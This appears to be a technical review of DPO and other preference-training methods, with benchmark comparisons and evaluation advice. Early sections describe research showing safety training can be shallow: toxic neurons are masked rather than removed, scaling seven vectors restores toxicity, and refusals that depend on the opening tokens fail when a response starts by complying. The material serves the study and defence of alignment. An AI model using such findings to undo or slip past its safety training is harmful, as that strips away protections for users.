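A model can show the trained character or refusals in tests while still being capable of its old behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues studied this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million parameters. They made preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences, with the model's ordinary continuation as the chosen response and an abusive one as the rejected. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce abuse, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

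To find out how, they looked at the model's feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ_i m_i v_i, with m_i = f(k_i · x)

Here x is the hidden state. Each value vector v_i makes certain words more likely, and its key vector k_i determines when v_i is active. The function f is close to zero for clearly negative inputs. Some value vectors mainly promote insults and obscenities.

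DPO hardly changed these vectors. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers moved the hidden state so that it no longer activated them. For example, if a toxic vector has the key (1, 0) and the hidden state is (2, 1), the product is 2 and the vector is active. If training moves the hidden state to (−3, 1), the product is −3 and the unchanged vector has almost no effect. When Lee and colleagues made the keys of just seven toxic vectors ten times larger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its value before DPO.

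Yang, Sondej and colleagues later found that this account was incomplete (*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024). In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons (each a pair of a key and a value vector) to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by switching these neurons off, this change should have produced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. It produced only 24 per cent of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17 per cent in Mistral 7B, 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

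The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Between 52 and 58 per cent of them shifted away from toxicity and the others shifted towards it, and the net effect was a reduction in toxicity. Changing only the neurons that shifted away from toxicity lowered the toxicity score more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers left out every neuron that shifted towards toxicity.

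Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, so a small disturbance anywhere in the model could bring them back. Lee and colleagues' experiment with the seven vectors supports this for GPT-2, though it required direct access to the weights. The small change in the weights is weaker evidence, since short training at a low learning rate usually has that effect. Both studies examined abusive language, which a model can avoid by choosing different words. They did not test whether a model that refuses a dangerous request keeps the relevant knowledge in the same way.

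### Safety beyond the first tokens

The effect of safety training can also be shallow in another sense, concentrated at the start of the response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. On harmful answers, each pair's token probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

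An opening like this prevents many harmful answers by itself. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the requests, but only 2 to 16 per cent when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase. Safety that depends on the opening is fragile, because a response that does not open with a refusal may continue much as the pretrained model's would. Later fine-tuning can also undo it, since it changes the first tokens most. Other researchers had already found that even harmless training data can make a model less safe.

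Ordinary training gives a model few examples of recovering from a bad start. People who write example refusals do not begin by complying, and a model that has learned to refuse rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. Qi and colleagues therefore added training examples in which the response starts to comply and then changes to a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training to later tokens and often made the model more robust. They also designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the model's predictions for the first tokens can change, which better preserved safety in later training.

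The first remedy, training the model to refuse even after it has begun to comply, should suit DPO. Both responses in a pair could begin with the same few words of compliance, then the chosen one would stop and refuse while the rejected one continued. The shared tokens cancel in the margin, so the loss would not train the model to write the harmful opening. In SFT, the developer would have to exclude those tokens from the loss to avoid this.

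Changing the training schedule may also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of DPO that, across three models, suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The staged models were also more robust when a response was already past its opening. But the larger effect may partly reflect more drift from the reference model, so developers who try the method should check that answers to harmless prompts have not got worse.

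### What to measure before and after

The tester should run the same prompts through the SFT model and the DPO model, with the same sampling settings. Each behaviour needs a test for the opposite mistake too:

| Behaviour | Test | Test for the opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of harmful requests that the model helps with | Share of similar-looking harmless requests that it refuses |
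| Honesty | Share of answers with unsupported claims | Share of known facts that it claims not to know |
| Character | Share of answers that show the intended traits | Accuracy and helpfulness of those answers |
| Response to objections | Share of correct answers that it abandons when a user objects | Share of wrong answers that it keeps after a valid correction |

A safety test that uses only harmful requests can't detect whether a model has started refusing harmless ones. If DPO reduced the share of harmful requests a model helps with from 20 to 5 per cent, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 4 to 30 per cent, the test would measure only the improvement. Wang and colleagues' safety test has this limitation, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

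Searching answers for refusal phrases is a poor substitute for reading them. For Mistral 7B v0.1 trained on human-labelled pairs, a keyword test counted 90 per cent of answers as harmful, whereas GPT-4o gave 4 per cent the top rating for harmfulness. Part of the difference may be that the GPT-4o figure excludes partly harmful answers, rated 3 or 4. Testers should report the share of answers at each rating and have people read a sample.

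Small test sets can miss important changes. With 100 requests, a fall in harmful answers from 10 to 5 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, the margin is about 2 points.

Some tests should also put the behaviour under strain, for example with several turns, a request to change style, or a conversation that already contains a poor answer. The tester should repeat the whole set of tests after any training that follows DPO, including fine-tuning by customers.

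## Choosing between DPO, a variant and reinforcement learning

Papers that propose an alternative to DPO nearly always report that it outperforms DPO. Meng and colleagues, who developed SimPO, warn that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines that were too weak. Comparisons are most informative when one team trains every method from the same model on the same data.

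### DPO against PPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that DPO can favour responses missing from the data. They also compared DPO with reinforcement learning on dialogue, safety and programming tasks. In the programming tasks, a program counted as correct if it passed the test cases.

| Task and model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Score from an outside reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
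| SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness score | −2.1 | −2.9 | −3.0 | +1.7 |
| APPS, introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved within five attempts (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | Solved with ten submissions (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

On dialogue, the gap was moderate. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, DPO turned a model that solved 15 per cent of the problems into one that wrote meaningless code. That looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method, since the training pairs came from the dataset and not from the model. The iterative DPO results are stronger evidence against DPO, because it did worse than SFT even with nearly perfect labels from the test cases and with most responses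 coming from the model. PPO's advantage over SFT depended on model size, however. On APPS, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model did slightly worse than the SFT model at all three levels of difficulty.

Xu and colleagues blame DPO's weaker results on the mismatch between the preference data and what the model writes. Starting from a model with only general SFT, DPO on SafeRLHF produced 55 per cent safe answers. SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 72 per cent, and removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 81 per cent. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 96 per cent but made the answers much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5 per cent from the original SFT model without any of these steps.

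PPO needed careful tuning to get its results. With a batch size of 64, it lowered the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Rescaling the reward signal within each batch brought the score back to 38.1, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4. A team that skipped these steps would have concluded that PPO makes the model worse, which may partly explain why DPO did so well in the 2023 experiments.

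Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap on a broader set of tasks. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each, and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. Its average score was 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from one dataset of Chatbot Arena votes, on which DPO made the model much less safe.

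They attribute this to PPO training on fresh responses, which lets it explore. They also found that the PPO models were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, even without examples of this in the prompt. The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the GSM8K score from 53 to 58, but the overall average by only 0.6 points.

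Both studies used models that are now old, and little new evidence for PPO has appeared since. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on work from 2024 for its claim that well-tuned PPO with fresh responses can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

### Eight algorithms at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) is the widest controlled comparison. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K's training problems, using one codebase for every method. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers, while SFT used the dataset's solutions. At the three largest sizes, the offline methods used full training up to 3B and adapters at 7B. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 test problems.

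| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, token-level | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
| GRPO, GSPO version | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – | – |
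| GRPO, CISPO version | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – | – |

Token-level GRPO was the best method at 1.5B parameters, scoring 8.9 points higher than DPO but using about eight times as much compute. The other two versions of GRPO did far worse, so the details of a reinforcement learning method can matter more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. Li had too little hardware to run GRPO at 3B or 7B.

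At 7B, SimPO moved from last to first among the offline methods, and SFT from first to last. Li attributes this to model size, because adapters and full training gave similar results at 3B. But SimPO's lead depends on counting only answers in the expected format, as the main columns do. With flexible matching, which accepts a correct number in other formats, DPO leads at 7B and SimPO is fourth of five. SFT is last on both measures.

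The 3B results have the same problem. The starting model scored 10.7 per cent with strict matching but 62.9 per cent with flexible matching. SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered the flexible score, to between 41 and 44 per cent in the original runs.

There are other reasons to doubt the 7B ranking. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points, but sampling error alone could produce a gap of nearly 3 points between two equally good models. A bug also gave every offline run the same data order regardless of its random seed, and Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing it. The 7B runs also took 330 to 460 minutes, compared with 12 or 13 at 3B. Model size alone does not explain so large a difference, so the set-ups may have differed in some other way.

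Most of the differences between methods disappeared outside GSM8K. At 1.5B, the five methods Li tested on MATH scored within 0.54 points of one another, although they were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. Six methods were within 0.47 points of one another on three general benchmarks. Training on school-level problems probably taught the models more about how to present an answer than how to reason, and Li also concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on tasks where format counts.

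### Twenty losses at 1.5B

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. Eleven variants averaged higher than DPO and eight averaged lower. The table shows some of the variants covered earlier.

| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
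| Conservative DPO | 50.7 | 1.9 | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| APO | 48.1 | 2.7 | −1.7 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, some low p-values will occur by chance, so Li divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19. At the resulting threshold of 0.0026, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

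The advice is sensible, but the experiment was too small to show that the variants are equally good. Li reports an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. By a standard calculation, with five seeds and a spread like DPO's, the difference would have to be about 7 or 8 points to give that chance. After the same correction, the results for ORPO are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 10. Five seeds are too few to confirm or rule out a gain of 4 points, which would be well worth having.

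The seeds were also less independent than they seem. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with identical training loss, probably because of the data-order bug. After fixing the bug, Li repeated five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The worst IPO run scored 52.0 and the best DPO run 49.6, which suggests a real difference between the two at these settings. However, β = 0.1 keeps the policy closer to the reference model under IPO than under DPO, so tuning might close the gap.

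SimPO did not get a fair test. Li says that the variants ran with their published default settings, but SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Meng and colleagues used β between 2.0 and 2.5 in their main experiments, with γ between 0.3 and 1.6. Other groups chose similar values:

- *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends β of 1.0 or 1.5 and γ of about 1.2.
- *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses β = 2 and γ = 1, and describes a γ/β ratio of about 0.5 as the recommended one.
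- The search in *ξ-DPO* covered β from 2 to 8.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched the lowest range, from 0.3 to 3.0.

Li set γ/β, the target gap between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, to 5, ten times the recommended value. To reach that gap, a typical token of the chosen response has to become about 150 times as probable as one of the rejected response. The low β also nearly disables the weight that reduces updates on pairs the policy already separates. If the chosen response's average log-probability is 2 higher, the pair's weight is 0.57 at Li's settings and 0.05 at β = 2 and γ = 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without such a weight produced gibberish. Li used the same settings at 7B, so neither SimPO's last place nor its first is good evidence of how it performs as other groups use it.

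### Other independent comparisons

SimPO came close to DPO when Geng and colleagues tuned its β and γ, trying four combinations. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on their best small-model pairs with each loss. The SimPO model averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks and the DPO model 63.4, compared with 57.2 for the SFT model. AlpacaEval accounts for most of the gap between SimPO and DPO, with scores of 28.4 and 36.1. Without it, the averages are 0.3 points apart. SimPO was slightly better on programming.

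Pan and colleagues also tuned both methods and found no consistent winner. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO, and chose SimPO as the best starting point, mainly because it was less sensitive to its settings and gave shorter answers. *ξ-DPO*, by contrast, presents SimPO's wide range of possible β values as a difficulty. With tuning, the two losses seem close enough that the winner depends on the data and the benchmark. Mahadik and colleagues found far larger differences between good and bad settings of DPO itself.

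Using fresh responses makes a more consistent difference than changing the loss. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues trained the same 8B SFT checkpoint in several ways and evaluated the resulting models on IFEval and on Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over several turns.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
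| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval, although it used an AI judge instead of the programs that check the constraints. A 2025 comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues also found that online DPO and GRPO gave similar results on mathematics.

### What released models use

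Several open model families still include a DPO stage. Most entries in the table come from Lambert, whose one-line summaries may group close variants under the name DPO. The Apertus entries come from the model's own report.

| Model | Loss | Preference data | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face, July 2025) | DPO | Reasoning traces | After SFT |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, November 2025) | DPO | Two-model pairs, plus judged pairs for the Instruct model | After SFT, before reinforcement learning |
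| LFM2 (Liquid AI, November 2025) | Length-normalised DPO | Semi-online responses | Before a final stage of reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA, December 2025) | DPO combined with BCO | Responses scored by a reward model that writes out its assessment | A single offline stage |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (2026) | Online DPO | The model's own responses | After reinforcement learning, before a short stage on the project's charter |
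| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Length-normalised offline DPO, then online DPO | Responses from 24 models, then the model's own | After reinforcement learning, as the last stage |

Geng and Lambert add that SmolLM3's developers arrived at a preference dataset similar to Olmo 3's. According to the descriptions, none of these models uses SimPO or KTO. The changes to DPO used in production are length normalisation, an added classifier loss and more recently generated responses.

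### Before or after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can only use tasks that a program can mark. DPO can train qualities that a program can't mark, such as tone, clarity and level of detail. If the checkable stage comes last, the developer can also run it for a long time with less risk of over-optimisation, because a test suite is harder to exploit than an AI judge.

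An earlier DPO stage can also make reinforcement learning more efficient by raising the model's success rate. GRPO learns from a prompt only if some of the sampled answers are right and some are wrong. With eight answers per prompt, raising the success rate from 2 to 10 per cent raises the share of prompts that produce both right and wrong answers from 15 to 57 per cent. Li's results fit this account. GRPO was no better than DPO at 0.5B, where the starting model solved a fifth of the problems, but was clearly better at 1.5B, where the starting model solved nearly a third.

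The Apertus developers chose the opposite order. At 70B, the DPO stages raised the average answer length from 253 to 495 tokens and the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, while IFEval and Multi-IF changed by less than a point. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect the judge's bias towards longer answers. But the preference stage also improved mathematics by 4 to 5 points and tool use by about 13 at both 8B and 70B. Although the DPO stages ran with thinking off, they also improved the models' average score in thinking mode, where the models reason before answering, by 4.2 points at 8B and 6.6 at 70B.

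The instruction-following comparison has no run with DPO before reinforcement learning, so it does not show which order is better. A reasonable rule is to put DPO first if the model rarely succeeds at the checkable tasks, and last if reinforcement learning has made its answers curt or awkward. A developer who can try both orders should compare the finished models, because a gain from one stage can disappear in the next.

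### A solid model or the best one

In his 2026 course, Lambert concludes that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He thinks a fixed dataset slightly limits how well the model can perform, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results. In his view, DPO works well in recipes like Olmo's, where training data from many teacher models leaves the model with uneven habits, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He presents these views as hypotheses, which outsiders can't easily test because the strongest commercial developers publish few details of their preference training.

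There are also good reasons to keep using DPO. Offline DPO is simple enough for a small team to test many datasets quickly. Lambert himself helped to build Olmo 3, whose Think model improved with DPO after further SFT had made it worse. The Apertus developers still found that DPO helped, even though they had a national supercomputer and a working reinforcement learning system.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Lambert's ceiling applies to training on a fixed dataset. The Apertus results support him on that point, since offline DPO left the IFEval score unchanged and online DPO raised it by 6 points. Online DPO uses the same loss but lacks much of the simplicity that appeals to small teams.

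### A decision procedure

1. **Identify what the SFT model gets wrong.** If it lacks knowledge or has never seen the task, improve the SFT data first. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, none of the 14 preference datasets moved factual knowledge by more than about a point.
2. **Check whether a program can mark the answers.** If so, sample eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts. When a good share of the prompts have both right and wrong answers, use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. When almost none do, try easier prompts, more SFT or a DPO stage first.
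3. **For goals without an answer key, choose the loss by the labels.** Use DPO for pairs and KTO or BCO for single ratings. A developer with no labels can make pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, after checking that they do not differ in some unwanted trait.
4. **Match the method to the compute.** With enough for a few training runs, use offline DPO and spend the budget on the data, the learning rate and β. With extra hardware for generation and an automatic judge, move to semi-online or online DPO once the offline results level off.
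5. **Change the loss only to fix a fault that shows up in tests.** Length normalisation is worth trying if answers grow too long, and an SFT term if good answers become unlikely. Each candidate should get as many tuning runs as DPO did.
6. **Consider PPO or GRPO with a learned reward model** if online DPO is not good enough, the reward model is accurate on the policy's own answers, and the team has time to tune the system. The 2024 results suggest the largest gains in programming and reasoning.

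Before switching to a new method, a developer should also check that the gain is larger than chance would explain. If scores vary between seeds by about 2 points, as they did for DPO at 1.5B parameters, and each method has three runs, a difference of less than about 4.5 points could be due to chance. A developer who sees a smaller gain should run more seeds or keep the simpler method.
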